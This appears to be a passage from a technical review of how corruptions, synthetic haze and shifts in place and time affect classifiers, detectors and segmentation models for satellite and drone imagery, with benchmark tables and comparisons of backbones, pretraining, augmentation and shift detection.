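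Scaling was the second-worst corruption for GeoRSCLIP ViT-L on AID, lowering its score by 20 points. None of the ten less harmful corruptions lowered it by much more than 5. A scene label depends largely on the overall layout, and an airport's runways remain visible through light noise or thin cloud. But weaker classifiers lost far more under the same corruptions, so the task alone does not explain this tolerance.

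Noise also does the most damage in segmentation. Li and colleagues tested eight models on aerial images of Potsdam, Germany, and salt-and-pepper noise was the worst corruption for five of them. For example, it lowered SatMAE's score from 59.5 to 36.1 on the usual measure, the IoU between predicted and true areas averaged over classes. Missing stripes or haze did the most damage to the other three models.

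Song and colleagues found that all seven models in their RS-OVSS-C benchmark scored lowest on average under Gaussian noise. Their own model, ROSE-SAM3, fell from 57.3 on clean images to 52.4 under noise and 55.8 under shadow, which, like cloud, affects only part of the image. Shadow and motion blur still weakened the outlines of objects and thin structures, but these make up few pixels and so have little effect on the average. The size of the losses is less certain than their order. One model, ActiveSAM, averaged 50.0 on corrupted images and only 47.9 on clean ones, so the two tests may have differed in more than the corruption.

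Corruption did less damage on REOBench's language tasks, lowering scores by an average of less than 4 points for captioning and less than 2 points for question answering.

### Why detectors lose so much less on REOBench

Detectors lost about 5 to 8 points on average in REOBench, compared with 31 to 36 on DOTA-C. The choice of corruptions explains almost none of this gap. Seven corruption types appear in similar form in both benchmarks, counting DOTA-C's separate results for brightness and contrast as one. The table compares the share of clean performance kept by two Oriented R-CNN detectors, one with a standard backbone on DOTA-C and one with the GeoRSCLIP ViT-L backbone on REOBench.

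| Corruption | DOTA-C | REOBench |
|---|---|---|
| Impulse or salt-and-pepper noise | 25% | 80% |
| Gaussian noise | 29% | 90% |
| Motion blur | 56% | 89% |
| Gaussian blur | 59% | 91% |
| JPEG compression | 67% | 94% |
| Fog or haze | 68% | 95% |
| Brightness and contrast | 72% | 95% |

The detectors would average 40.5 on DOTA-C and 63.2 on REOBench over these seven types alone, only about 0.2 points below their averages over all corruptions. The order of the corruptions is also the same in both columns, except that Gaussian noise and motion blur are swapped.

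Differences in severity explain much more, at least for noise. The standard deviation of Gaussian noise is 0.08 at level 1 and 0.38 at level 5 in the ImageNet-C software, compared with 0.04 and 0.08 in REOBench. If DOTA-C uses the ImageNet-C settings, its mildest Gaussian noise is as strong as REOBench's strongest. Impulse noise replaces 3% to 27% of the pixel values in ImageNet-C, while salt-and-pepper noise replaces 0.5% to 5% of the pixels in REOBench.

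*Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) reports that, on everyday photographs, corruptions designed for robustness benchmarks generally lowered detection scores more than distortions from image-quality research did. The image-quality distortions imitate plausible defects and may leave the objects intact.

Noise may rank first on DOTA-C partly because the benchmark applies far more of it than a working satellite sensor would produce. In an image of typical brightness, even the severe noise in the sensor-based RSPDBench is only about a quarter as strong as the mildest noise in the ImageNet-C software.

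Severity cannot explain the whole gap between the DOTA-C and REOBench results. The JPEG compression settings are fairly close, with quality falling from 25 to 7 in ImageNet-C and from 30 to 10 in REOBench. Yet under JPEG compression the detector kept 67% of its performance on DOTA-C and 94% on REOBench.

Part of this remaining difference probably comes from the datasets. In the tests by Michaelis and colleagues, the share of performance that detectors kept varied just as widely between datasets of ordinary photographs. JPEG compresses an image in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. Many of DOTA's small vehicles cover only a few blocks, so they lose most of their detail. DIOR's training images also vary in weather and quality, which may have prepared the detectors for mild degradation.

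The backbone could explain some of the rest, although changing it moved the share kept on DOTA-C by less than 12 points in tests by He and colleagues. Researchers would have to run the same detector on both datasets with both sets of severity levels to separate these causes.

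## Which models and training methods withstand corruption best?

When the type of corruption can't be predicted, the choice of backbone has one of the largest measured effects on robustness in overhead images. Replacing one detector's ResNet-50 backbone with ConvNeXt-T raised its rPC on DOTA-C from 52.5% to 63.8%. Training on a corruption can help more if it is predictable. For example, training on unlabeled hazy images raised a drone-image detector's score in haze from 34.6 to 66.9. Enlarging a network or rotating its training images has had smaller and less reliable effects.

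### Building rotation into the detector

ReDet kept 59.9% of its performance on clean images when tested on DOTA-C, the largest share among the eleven detectors that He and colleagues compared. The other ten, which all use an ordinary ResNet-50 backbone, kept between 52.5% and 54.6%. ReDet uses a version of that backbone redesigned to handle rotation.

An ordinary convolutional layer is equivariant to shifts: if an object moves, its features move with it and otherwise stay the same. For an image x, a shift T and features Φ, this means

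Φ(T x) = T Φ(x)

In an ordinary network, rotating the image does not simply rotate the feature maps. ReDet's backbone makes the features change predictably for a fixed set of angles. It applies each filter in several rotated copies and keeps one feature map per copy. If the copies are 45 degrees apart, turning the image by 45 degrees turns all the maps and moves each response to the map for the next angle, without otherwise changing the features.

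The detector must also remove the effect of heading to recognize a truck facing north and a truck facing east as the same kind of object. For each region that may contain an object, ReDet turns the features upright and reorders the feature maps to match the direction of the box, so both trucks give the same features. RoI Transformer, the older design on which ReDet builds, also turns the region, but its features come from an ordinary backbone, so they still depend on the truck's heading.

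ReDet and RoI Transformer score almost the same on clean images, 76.7 and 76.1, but ReDet leads by 6 points under corruption. Its lead is 13.9 points under fog, 11.8 under changed contrast and 11.2 under frost. The lead is 4 to 5 points under the four kinds of noise and 0.9 under JPEG compression, and ReDet scores 1.8 points lower under elastic distortion. ReDet also keeps the largest share of its score under cloud, 86.3% against 78.9% to 81.5% for the other detectors.

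He and colleagues attribute ReDet's robustness to its rotation-invariant features. They may be right, but it is unclear why these features would help most in fog, which does not rotate objects. Perhaps each filter learns from objects in every orientation and so depends less on details that fog removes. ReDet's backbone also needed its own pretraining, and they did not test the backbone separately from the step that aligns each region.

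Other differences in detector design affected robustness much less. One-stage detectors kept 52.7% to 54.6% of their performance on clean images, and two-stage detectors other than ReDet kept 52.5% to 54.4%. Two-stage detectors generally scored higher on corrupted images, mainly because they scored higher on clean ones.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

He and colleagues then changed only the backbone of RoI Transformer. Despite the detector's name, this backbone is normally convolutional. They tried two newer families, Swin and ConvNeXt. Swin is a transformer that computes attention within small windows of the image. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network with several design ideas taken from transformers.

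| Backbone | Type | Parameters (millions) | Clean | mPC | rPC | Share kept under cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 26 | 76.1 | 39.9 | 52.5% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-101 | Convolutional | 45 | 74.3 | 38.8 | 52.2% | 78.0% |
| ResNet-152 | Convolutional | 60 | 75.1 | 39.5 | 52.6% | 79.5% |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutional | 28 | 75.0 | 47.8 | 63.8% | 86.0% |
| Swin-T | Transformer | 28 | 77.5 | 43.4 | 56.0% | 81.1% |
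| Swin-S | Transformer | 50 | 77.1 | 44.5 | 57.8% | 82.1% |
| Swin-B | Transformer | 88 | 77.7 | 45.1 | 58.0% | 83.5% |
| Swin-L | Transformer | 197 | 77.7 | 47.8 | 61.5% | 85.9% |

ResNet-50, Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T are similar in size, so they make the fairest comparison. ConvNeXt-T has the lowest clean score of the three and the highest score under corruption. It scores 1.1 points lower than ResNet-50 on clean images and 7.9 points higher on corrupted ones. The gain is 13 to 14 points for each kind of noise and 14 for fog. Elastic distortion is the only corruption under which it scores lower than ResNet-50, by 3 points.

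This result does not support the idea that transformers are generally more robust than convolutional networks, but the rankings of Mei and colleagues appear to favor transformers for scene classification. On AID-NN, a transformer ranked first under five of the seven corruptions. Swin-T ranked first under fog, rain and snow, although it was third on clean images. Convolutional networks ranked first under Poisson and random noise.

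For detection, their rankings favor convolutional models instead. The convolutional detectors YOLOv5 or YOLOv3 came first under each of the seven corruptions on DOTA-NN, and the detector with a Swin backbone was usually third. But these three were also the top three on clean images, in the same order, so the rankings under corruption may largely reflect how well the detectors performed without it.

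Vinaykumar and Kamasani compared two convolutional detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv11, with a transformer detector, RT-DETR, on drone images of people. On the SARD dataset, RT-DETR lost the largest share of its recall in all four groups of corruptions. On HERIDAL, it lost the least of the three under flood effects such as glare and muddy water, and the most under smoke and firelight.

The detectors differed most in low light. On HERIDAL images with a third of the original light, Faster R-CNN found 45% of the people, YOLOv11 found 5% and RT-DETR found none. On SARD, however, YOLOv11 did best under the strongest motion blur and RT-DETR did worst. Small differences in these results mean little, because when Vinaykumar and Kamasani trained YOLOv11 three times on SARD, the share of people it found with a third of the light ranged from 18% to 23%.

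Differences in training may also explain part of Swin's and ConvNeXt's lead over ResNet-50. Their standard pretrained weights come from longer training with more heavily altered images than the original ResNet-50 weights. Training differences are less likely to explain ConvNeXt-T's lead of almost 8 points in rPC over Swin-T, since those two families have similar training recipes.

RoI Transformer with a ConvNeXt-T backbone and ReDet, which has its own way of handling rotation, reach similar scores. RoI Transformer is 1.9 points ahead under DOTA-C's corruptions, while ReDet is 1.7 points ahead under cloud. He and colleagues did not test a detector that combines a ConvNeXt-style backbone with ReDet's handling of rotation.

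### Larger models

Within the Swin family, larger backbones kept more of their performance under corruption. rPC rises by 2 points from Swin-T to Swin-B, which has three times as many parameters, and by another 3.5 points from Swin-B to Swin-L, which has roughly twice as many as Swin-B. But Swin-L's pretraining also included ImageNet-22K, a much larger dataset than the standard ImageNet used for the other backbones, so the 3.5-point gain may come from the additional data.

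ResNet shows no such trend. ResNet-152 has more than twice as many parameters as ResNet-50 but nearly identical rPC. ConvNeXt-T matches Swin-L's mPC with a seventh of the parameters, so a better design can raise mPC as much as a much larger model can.

In REOBench, Li and colleagues compared two sizes of transformer backbone, ViT-B and ViT-L, in two models pretrained by image-text matching, RemoteCLIP and GeoRSCLIP. For scene classification on AID, the larger backbone lost fewer points under corruption:

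- RemoteCLIP: 5.1 points instead of 7.9.
- GeoRSCLIP: 5.6 points instead of 8.3.

Over a third of this improvement comes from motion blur alone, whose true strength on AID is uncertain.

For detection on DIOR, larger backbones scored about 9 points higher than smaller ones on corrupted images, so they are the better choice for a user who expects poor images. The larger backbones lost 6.2 and 6.4 points to corruption, while the smaller ones lost about 5.5, and Li and colleagues suggest that a larger backbone may make detectors more sensitive to corruption. However, the larger backbones scored almost 10 points higher on clean images, and both sizes kept about 91% of their clean performance.

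Segmentation results are stronger evidence against larger backbones. GeoRSCLIP kept 86% of its clean score with ViT-L and 90% with ViT-B. The ViT-L version scored 5 points higher on clean images, but under salt-and-pepper noise it scored 37.0, compared with 48.2 for ViT-B.

Patch size may explain this better than model size. The ViT-B backbones cut an image into patches of 32 by 32 pixels, and the ViT-L backbones into patches of 14 by 14. The network can therefore average out noise over 1,024 pixels in a large patch but only 196 in a small one. The detection results fit this idea, since salt-and-pepper noise lowered scores by 11 to 14 points with the small patches and by 6 to 7 with the large ones. The classification results are mixed, though, and Li and colleagues did not test the same backbone with different patch sizes.

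### Pretraining

For scene classification, robustness differs greatly between types of pretraining. Li and colleagues compared models pretrained by reconstructing masked images, models pretrained by matching images with text, and systems that connect an image encoder to a large language model. They tested some models zero-shot, meaning without any training on AID. For the others, they added a final layer and trained it on AID.

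| Model type on AID | Models | Clean accuracy | Points lost | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked images, final layer trained | 5 | 72–91% | 12–29 | 65–83% |
| Image-text, final layer trained | 4 | 95–97% | 5–8 | 91–95% |
| Image-text, zero-shot | 2 | 66–81% | 6 | 91–93% |
| Language-model-based, zero-shot | 5 | 66–88% | 4–5 | 93–95% |

Li and colleagues suggest that training a network to match images with text teaches it broad features of a scene, which survive damage to individual pixels. They argue that training it to reconstruct images makes it depend on local detail.

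The language-model-based systems lost the fewest accuracy points under corruption, but they started from lower accuracies. The image-text models with the larger backbone kept a similar share of their accuracy on clean images, about 94% to 95%. They were also more accurate under corruption, at 90% to 92%, compared with 83% for the best language-model-based system.

Zero-shot testing doesn't seem to make the losses look smaller. Li and colleagues tested the larger versions of RemoteCLIP and GeoRSCLIP both ways, and each model's losses differed by half a point or less. Training GeoChat on the captioning dataset raised its clean score from 41 to 71 and its loss from 1.8 to 3.1 points, so it kept 96% of its score with or without this training.

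A low starting accuracy cannot fully explain the gap between the masked-image models and the rest. SatMAE++, a masked-image model, had higher clean accuracy than any of the language-model-based systems but still lost 24 points.

But three of the five masked-image models reached only 72% to 85% accuracy on clean images, less than the best networks of 2016 achieved with less training data. The final training step may have fitted these models poorly to AID. When a classifier has low confidence in its label for a clean image, a small disturbance is enough to change that label.

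The individual results also fit poorly with the proposed explanation that masked-image models depend on local detail. If they do, noise should hurt all of them. RVSA, one such model, lost 52 points under Gaussian noise, but SatMAE lost less than 1 and was weakest against haze.

The gap between masked-image and image-text models is also much smaller in other tasks. In detection, masked-image models kept 88% to 91% of their clean performance and image-text models about 91%. In segmentation, masked-image models kept 83% to 87% and image-text models 86% to 90%, but the best masked-image model scored almost 10 points higher on corrupted images than the best image-text model. Li and colleagues trained larger additional components on top of the backbones for these tasks, which may have reduced the influence of pretraining.

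The amount of pretraining data is another possible cause. RemoteCLIP and GeoRSCLIP build on CLIP, which OpenAI trained on about 400 million captioned images from the web, while the masked-image models learned from far fewer. An experiment would have to pretrain both kinds of model on the same images to show whether the captions themselves make a difference.

Newer foundation models may lose even less, at least in segmentation. Song and colleagues tested methods built on SAM 3, a model that outlines whatever a user names. One of them, SegEarth-OV3, kept 96% of its clean score on their corruption benchmark, compared with 89% for RSCLIP, which relies on the older CLIP.

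Song and colleagues also gave SAM 3 more descriptions of each class, such as several ways to describe a building. This raised the average score on corrupted images across four datasets from 52.0 to 55.1 without retraining. The gain is better described as a general improvement than as added robustness, because scores on clean images rose by similar amounts on the two datasets that allow a comparison. The extra descriptions also slowed the system from 4.2 to 2.5 images per second.

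### Random rotation and mosaics

Developers often use data augmentation, which randomly alters training images to make them more varied. He and colleagues tested two kinds that do not resemble the corruptions in DOTA-C. One rotates each image by a random angle, and the other, mosaic, combines four images into one.

| Detector | Augmentation | Clean | mPC | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoI Transformer | None | 76.1 | 39.9 | 52.5% |
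| RoI Transformer | Random rotation | 76.4 | 41.2 | 54.0% |
| RoI Transformer | Mosaic | 74.4 | 39.1 | 52.6% |
| Rotated RetinaNet | None | 68.4 | 37.3 | 54.6% |
| Rotated RetinaNet | Random rotation | 66.4 | 36.5 | 54.9% |
| Rotated RetinaNet | Mosaic | 67.6 | 36.0 | 53.3% |

Random rotation slightly raised RoI Transformer's score on corrupted images without lowering its score on clean ones. It lowered both scores for Rotated RetinaNet, whose rPC rose only because the clean score fell by more. Mosaic lowered both scores for both detectors. Most of these changes are small enough that another training run might reverse them. The detectors also trained for only 12 passes through the data, which may be too few to benefit from the added variety.

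Random rotation during training raised RoI Transformer's rPC by 1.5 points. ReDet, which builds rotation into the network itself, has an rPC 7.4 points higher than RoI Transformer without augmentation. If ReDet's lead comes from how it handles rotation, this design improved robustness much more than adding rotated examples did.

### Training on the corruption itself

Vinaykumar and Kamasani tested whether detectors could learn to handle low light. They continued training the three detectors already trained on clean SARD images, using two versions of every image, one clean and one darkened to a third or an eighth of its light. They kept the darkest level, at which none of the detectors had found anyone before, for testing.

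| Detector | People found at the darkest level | Average change in recall under other corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv11 | 18.8% | −1.9 points |
| Faster R-CNN | 12.1% | +3.7 points |
| RT-DETR | 5.9% | −4.3 points |

At least some of the detectors' earlier failure came from training without images this dark. YOLOv11 still missed four out of five people, though some of these misses may depend on the confidence threshold, which Vinaykumar and Kamasani set on clean images. Its average precision at the darkest level, which takes all thresholds into account, rose from almost zero to 36.8.

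The side effects differed between detectors. RT-DETR lost 3 points of recall on clean images and more than 3 points in 17 of the 24 tests with other corruptions. Faster R-CNN improved on average under those corruptions, including smoke, dust and rain, although its additional training images showed only darkness. Earlier work on photographs found that training on one corruption helped little with others, so the experiment would be worth repeating. The extra training barely helped with real darkness. On 300 real night images, YOLOv11 found 4 of 759 people after the training, compared with 2 before.

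### Restoring images before detection

Another approach is to clean the image before detection, for example with a network that removes haze. The detector needs no retraining, but a separate restoration network usually handles only one or a few kinds of damage. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Teaching in adverse scenes* that restoration often barely improves detection and can remove fine detail, which is a particular problem in drone images with objects of many sizes.

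The most direct comparison between restoring corrupted images and training on them uses pictures of small drones against the sky, so it may not apply fully to overhead images. In *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog*, Pouladi, Ahsani and colleagues (2026) trained three sizes of the YOLO11 detector on image sets in which 0%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 100% of the pictures had artificial fog. They tested each detector on clear images, on images with five densities of fog, and on foggy images restored by a network called DehazeFormer.

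Fog mainly made the detectors miss drones. Image restoration recovered part of the loss for detectors trained only on clear images. Training on foggy images brought performance much closer to the clear-image level, and restoration then helped little or even hurt performance. Most of the improvement from this training came from including any foggy images, and their exact proportion mattered less.

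The effect of restoration varied widely in one test video. Pouladi and colleagues scored tracking on a scale where 1 is perfect and every miss, false alarm or confusion between drones lowers the score. The smallest detector, trained on clear images, scored 1.00 on the clear video. Restoration raised its score from 0.27 to 0.99 in medium fog and from 0 to 0.28 in the densest fog.

When half of its training images were foggy, the same detector scored 0.57 in the densest fog and 0.66 after restoration. Restoration lowered the score of the next larger detector, trained with the same proportion of foggy images, from 0.58 to 0.11. Both fog-trained detectors still scored 1.00 on the clear video, but one easy video is weak evidence that training on fog does not lower scores on clear images in general.

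The harm probably arises because restored images differ from both clear and foggy ones. A detector trained on foggy images learns how drones look in fog, but those images lack the altered edges and textures that restoration leaves.

### Adapting to haze without new labels

Training a detector on real hazy images normally requires someone to draw boxes around the objects in them. Chen and colleagues' method, SF-TMAT, avoids this by using labeled clear images and unlabeled hazy ones. One network, the teacher, predicts boxes on the hazy images, and a second network, the student, learns from the high-confidence predictions. The student also has to reconstruct hidden parts of the hazy images' features, which encourages it to use an object's surroundings when haze obscures the object.

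The difficulty is deciding which of the teacher's boxes to trust. A high threshold discards most trucks and buses, which are rare and which the teacher recognizes with less confidence. A low one lets in many false cars. SF-TMAT therefore sets a separate threshold for each class, based on

threshold = 0.5 × √m − 0.2 × v

where m is the average confidence for that class and v is the variance of the confidence scores. If cars have an average confidence of 0.64 and trucks 0.25, the thresholds are about 0.40 and 0.25 before the variance term. This term is a minor correction. The variance of scores between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 0.25, so it lowers the threshold by at most 0.05. The method also blends each new threshold with the previous one to prevent sudden jumps.

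Chen and colleagues tested SF-TMAT on HazyDet, a set of drone images with artificial haze. A Deformable DETR detector trained only on clear images had an AP50 of 34.6 in haze. With SF-TMAT, the same type of detector reached 66.9. The score rose from 13.6 to 44.9 for trucks and from 48.8 to 77.9 for cars.

Most of this improvement comes from using the unlabeled hazy images, and little from SF-TMAT's particular design. Four earlier adaptation methods scored between 64.0 and 65.8 on the same test, and two of them did better than SF-TMAT on cars. SF-TMAT also scored higher than six detectors trained with labels, the best of which reached 65.0. But none of those six was Deformable DETR, so the comparison does not show that unlabeled images are as useful as labeled ones.

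Two features of the test may make the result look better than it would be in practice. HazyDet's clear and hazy training images are paired by scene, so the two sets differ only in haze, whereas an operator's own hazy images would usually show other places as well. The comparison also covers only hazy test images, so it does not show how much performance the adapted detector loses in clear weather.

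## Do synthetic corruptions predict failures on real images?

Scores on synthetic haze can predict which object detectors will do best in real haze, at least if the detectors have also trained on some real examples. They are poor predictors of how much performance a detector will lose or whether a remedy will help. No published study appears to correlate scores on synthetic corruptions with failures of deployed satellite or drone systems. Corruption benchmarks also leave out changes of place and time. In one test on real satellite images, moving to a new flood region cut detection scores by more than half.

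### Which corruptions occur overhead

Some corruptions in the overhead benchmarks come from ground photography and make little physical sense for satellite images. Rain leaves streaks in a ground photograph because the drops fall across the camera's view. A satellite looks down through the rain, and a drop 3 millimeters wide would cover about a ten-thousandth of a 30-centimeter pixel. The rain cloud would usually hide the ground anyway. Drones can fly below the cloud, where drops may land on the lens and a tilted camera can record streaks.

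Falling snowflakes are also too small to show up in satellite images. Snow affects these images when it covers roads and parked cars, and adding a layer of simulated flakes does not reproduce that.

Zoom blur is the least realistic corruption. A satellite 600 kilometers up would have to descend 60 kilometers during one exposure to produce a 10% zoom. A drone at 50 meters, climbing at 5 meters per second, rises one centimeter during a 1/500-second exposure, which shifts the edge of a 4,000-pixel-wide image by less than half a pixel.

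Motion blur is more plausible, because a satellite's own movement can smear an image along its flight path. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) imitate this by averaging each pixel with its horizontal neighbors, over widths of 3 to 21 pixels. They caution that such corruptions approximate real conditions but do not replace them.

Cloud, haze and missing stripes all occur in real images, but the simulations simplify them. DOTA-Cloudy, for example, leaves out the shadows that clouds cast on the ground.

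The usual model of haze mixes the light from the scene with light scattered by the air:

hazy image = clear image × t + A × (1 − t), where t = e^(−βd)

Here A is the brightness of the scattered light, β is the density of the haze, and d is the distance to each point in the scene. For a satellite looking straight down, the light from every point passes through roughly the same amount of haze, so REOBench's even blend with white is a fair approximation. For a tilted drone camera, haze reduces the contrast of distant objects much more than that of near ones. If β is 0.045 per meter, a car 20 meters away keeps 41% of its contrast and one 60 meters away keeps 7%.

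The formula produces realistic fog only if the distances it uses are realistic. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) applied it to videos of drones filmed from the ground. They had no measured distances, so they made the fog thickest at the center of each image. Most of the drones are also near the center, because the camera operators were tracking them. The detector's mAP50-95 fell by 96% in the densest fog, and some of that loss may come from the fog's position.

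Faruk and colleagues checked two of their simulated defects against real Sentinel-2 images. The satellite records two overlapping near-infrared bands, one with 10-meter pixels and one with 20-meter pixels. After they blurred and shrank the sharper band, it closely matched the real coarser band, with median correlations of 0.993 to 0.998. Even the mildest misalignment between bands in their benchmark, 0.3 pixels, is larger than the real misalignment, which was typically 0.02 to 0.05 pixels, though the mission's requirements allow a shift of 0.3 pixels.

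At the mildest level, each of the four single defects lowered scores by less than 1% on average. At the severe level, reduced resolution lowered scores by 33% and noise by 10%. Most of the measured drop in scores therefore comes from defects more severe than these satellites should produce.

### Real and simulated haze

A synthetic corruption may look realistic and still predict a network's errors poorly. Testing this requires labeled images with real degradation. *HazyDet* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to such a test. Its dataset has 11,000 drone images with artificial haze and 600 taken in real fog. The real-fog images are split into 400 for training and 200 for testing.

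Researchers scored 20 detectors on both synthetic and real haze. The two rankings had a correlation of about 0.9, where 1 would mean the same order. The same two detectors came first and second in both.

However, 17 of the 20 had also trained on the 400 real foggy images. The other three, which were built for bad weather, kept their original training procedures, and two of them did much worse in real haze than expected from their synthetic scores. One of these, TogetherNet, scored 2.3 points higher than the general-purpose detector YOLOX in synthetic haze but 10.2 points lower in real haze.

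Another detector, VFNet, scored 49.5 in synthetic haze. In real haze it scored 25.6, and the extra training on real fog raised that to 35.6, so the synthetic score alone could not have predicted the real one.

Synthetic haze was a worse predictor of how much restoring images helps. Feng and colleagues trained a Faster R-CNN detector only on clear images, then tested it on hazy images cleaned with nine methods. Without cleaning, the detector's mAP was 39.5 in synthetic haze and 21.5 in real haze. The table shows how five of the methods changed these scores.

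| Dehazing method | Change in synthetic haze | Change in real haze |
|---|---|---|
| RIDCP | +5.3 | +2.7 |
| DCP | +4.5 | −0.9 |
| C2PNet | +3.4 | +0.9 |
| DehazeFormer | +3.0 | +0.4 |
| GridDehaze | −0.6 | −1.9 |

All nine methods did worse in real haze than in synthetic haze. DCP fell from second best on the synthetic images to second worst on the real ones. RIDCP was the best on both, so a developer who chose by the synthetic test would still have picked the right method, but would have expected twice the benefit it gave in real haze.

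The real test set is small, with only 142 trucks, yet trucks account for a third of the mAP. The real and synthetic images also show different scenes, so the gap between the scores does not depend only on how realistic the synthetic haze is. Without images of the foggy scenes in clear weather, it is impossible to calculate how much the real fog reduced performance.

Research on ground photographs also gives reasons for caution. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that methods that protected classifiers against synthetic changes gave little or no consistent benefit on real shifts. *COCO-O* (2023) still called it unclear whether simulated corruptions approximate real conditions. However, in *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) cite a study in which training on artificially blurred photographs improved results on real blurry ones.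 Perhaps the benefit carries over when the simulation closely matches the real defect.

Aerial researchers still rely heavily on simulation, even when they study distribution shift. *Multiple Distribution Shift -- Aerial (MDS-A)* (2025), for instance, consists of aerial datasets in six kinds of simulated weather.

### New places, years and disasters

Koh and colleagues tested changes of place and time with FMoW-WILDS, one of their ten datasets with real shifts. The classifier assigns each satellite image to one of 62 categories of buildings and land use, such as schools and shopping malls. The training images were taken before a cutoff year and the test images after it. Both sets cover all five world regions, in different proportions, and the main score is accuracy in the region where the classifier does worst.

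In their example, a classifier correctly labeled 55.3% of the images from the Americas but only 32.8% of those from Africa. An overall average can hide this difference. With nine images from the Americas for every one from Africa, it would be 53%. Uneven training data may be part of the cause. Rolf and colleagues note that large labeled collections, including the one behind FMoW-WILDS, cover populated areas of the Global North more densely.

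*EarthShift* (Doerksen and Kerner, 2026) tested eight geospatial foundation models on 11 tasks. It paired datasets that differ in, for example, place, time, scale or sensor, and compared each model's scores on familiar and shifted data. The models did about 20% worse on the shifted data, whatever their design, size or pretraining. They were about as robust as general vision models and networks trained from scratch on the task. After full fine-tuning, no model was best under more than two of the five types of shift.

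In REOBench's classification test, by contrast, the type of pretraining made a large difference to performance under corruption. The comparison is loose because the two benchmarks use different tasks and sets of models, but it is still a reason not to choose a model for new regions by its corruption score.

The losses can be much larger for object detection. Al-Emadi, Yang and Ofli (2025), in *Benchmarking Object Detectors under Real-World Distribution Shifts in Satellite Imagery*, built three datasets. One covers 16 classes of objects in tropical, dry and temperate climates. The other two cover damaged and undamaged buildings, one after floods in India and the United States and the other after four hurricanes. For each test area, they compared detectors trained on that area with detectors of the same type trained elsewhere. The table gives mAP50-95 for two of the six detectors. GLIP, unlike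 Faster R-CNN, learned from images paired with text.

| Test area | Faster R-CNN, trained there | Faster R-CNN, trained elsewhere | GLIP, trained there | GLIP, trained elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical climate | 7.2 | 3.9 | 9.8 | 6.3 |
| Dry climate | 7.5 | 6.0 | 8.8 | 8.2 |
| Floods, India | 4.5 | 1.3 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Floods, United States | 25.5 | 1.8 | 30.7 | 11.9 |
| Hurricane Florence | 34.5 | 8.6 | 40.8 | 19.0 |

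Across all six detectors, the loss was 7% to 56% between climates, 51% to 93% between flood regions and 53% to 86% between hurricanes. Each comparison uses the same test images, so harder images cannot explain the losses.

Other differences between the training sets might explain these results. The dry-climate training set has 43,000 objects, while each of the other two has more than 117,000. Detectors trained on those larger sets may have lost so little in the dry zone because they had more examples to learn from. The hurricane training sets also differ in their share of damaged buildings, which is about 21% for Hurricane Florence and 82% for Hurricane Matthew.

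Training on more varied data reduced the losses. GLIP scored 30.7 on Florence after training on the three other hurricanes together, up from an average of 19.0 after training on just one of them. The combined training set also had more images, so the gain may not come from variety alone.

When Al-Emadi and colleagues took detectors trained on tropical images and tested them on images of dry areas, performance fell mainly because the detectors misclassified objects. An operator would still see a box around the object, but with the wrong label.

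Scene classifiers also lose accuracy when the dataset changes. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained three classifiers on the scene dataset RESISC45 and tested them on AID images from classes the two datasets share. Accuracy fell from 97–98% to 88–93% on AID, and to 84–91% on UCMerced, an older dataset. These images had no added corruption, yet the 5 to 9 point losses on AID are similar to the losses of the best classifiers in REOBench under corruption.

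### Flagging unfamiliar images

A system can try to detect when unforeseen shifts have made its images unfamiliar and pass those images to a person. The simplest approach is to set aside predictions with low confidence. Lehmann and colleagues tested this on 16 pretrained networks and found that it fails when wrong predictions have high confidence. Under simulated cloud over the whole image, average accuracy fell from 84% to 15%, but confidence did not fall as far. The average gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from 32 to 82 percentage points across networks.

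Two standard corrections, rescaling the confidence scores on clean images and averaging several classifiers, failed under corruption. A classifier designed to estimate its own uncertainty roughly halved the gap under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

Shift detectors are another way to find unfamiliar images. Almansour and Tonguz compared methods from three open-source libraries. Some score each image separately, using the classifier's outputs or internal features. The usual measure of their quality is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

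The six methods that score single images reached only 0.71 to 0.77 when RESISC45 was the familiar data and UCMerced the unfamiliar data. A threshold that judged 95% of one group correctly would misjudge 83% to 88% of the other. The methods took only 0.15 to 3.7 milliseconds per image on a server's graphics processor, not counting the time to run the classifier, and the most accurate method was the slowest.

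Other methods collect a batch of 16, 32 or 64 images and run a statistical test for differences from the training data. Larger batches generally made shifts easier to detect. The Cramér-von Mises test detected most shifts with only 16 images, but a test based on the Hellinger distance often missed them in small batches. Almansour and Tonguz measured how often the tests flagged shifted batches, which does not account for false alarms on unshifted ones. Collecting a batch also delays detection, by 16 seconds for the smallest batch and 64 seconds for the largest if a drone takes one picture per second.

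Ekim, Tadesse and colleagues (2024), in *Distribution Shifts at Scale*, developed a method called TARDIS that learns from unlabeled images collected in use. It leaves the original network unchanged and works in four steps:

1. Run training images and newly collected images through the network and record its internal features.
2. Group all the images into clusters with similar features.
3. Label the new images in each cluster as familiar if the share of training images there is high enough, and as unfamiliar otherwise.
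4. Train a small classifier on these labels to recognize unfamiliar images from their features.

For example, if the required share is 50%, a cluster with 5 training images and 45 new ones marks those 45 as unfamiliar.

Ekim and colleagues tested TARDIS on 17 shifts. Its AUROC was 0.89 for a network trained on western Europe and tested on eastern Europe, and between 0.93 and 1.00 for changes of disaster or date. Ten further tests each left one land-cover class out of training. TARDIS detected images of seas and lakes perfectly but did little better than chance on highways, with an AUROC of 0.56. Even a version trained with the correct labels reached only 0.63 on highways, so the network's features barely separate highways from the other classes, probably because the images contain many of the same fields and buildings.

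These scores are mostly higher than those in the comparison by Almansour and Tonguz, but they were measured on different shifts. In their own tests, Ekim and colleagues found that TARDIS only matched the best existing methods. It also has to learn from a sample of new images, so it may miss kinds of shift that the sample does not contain.

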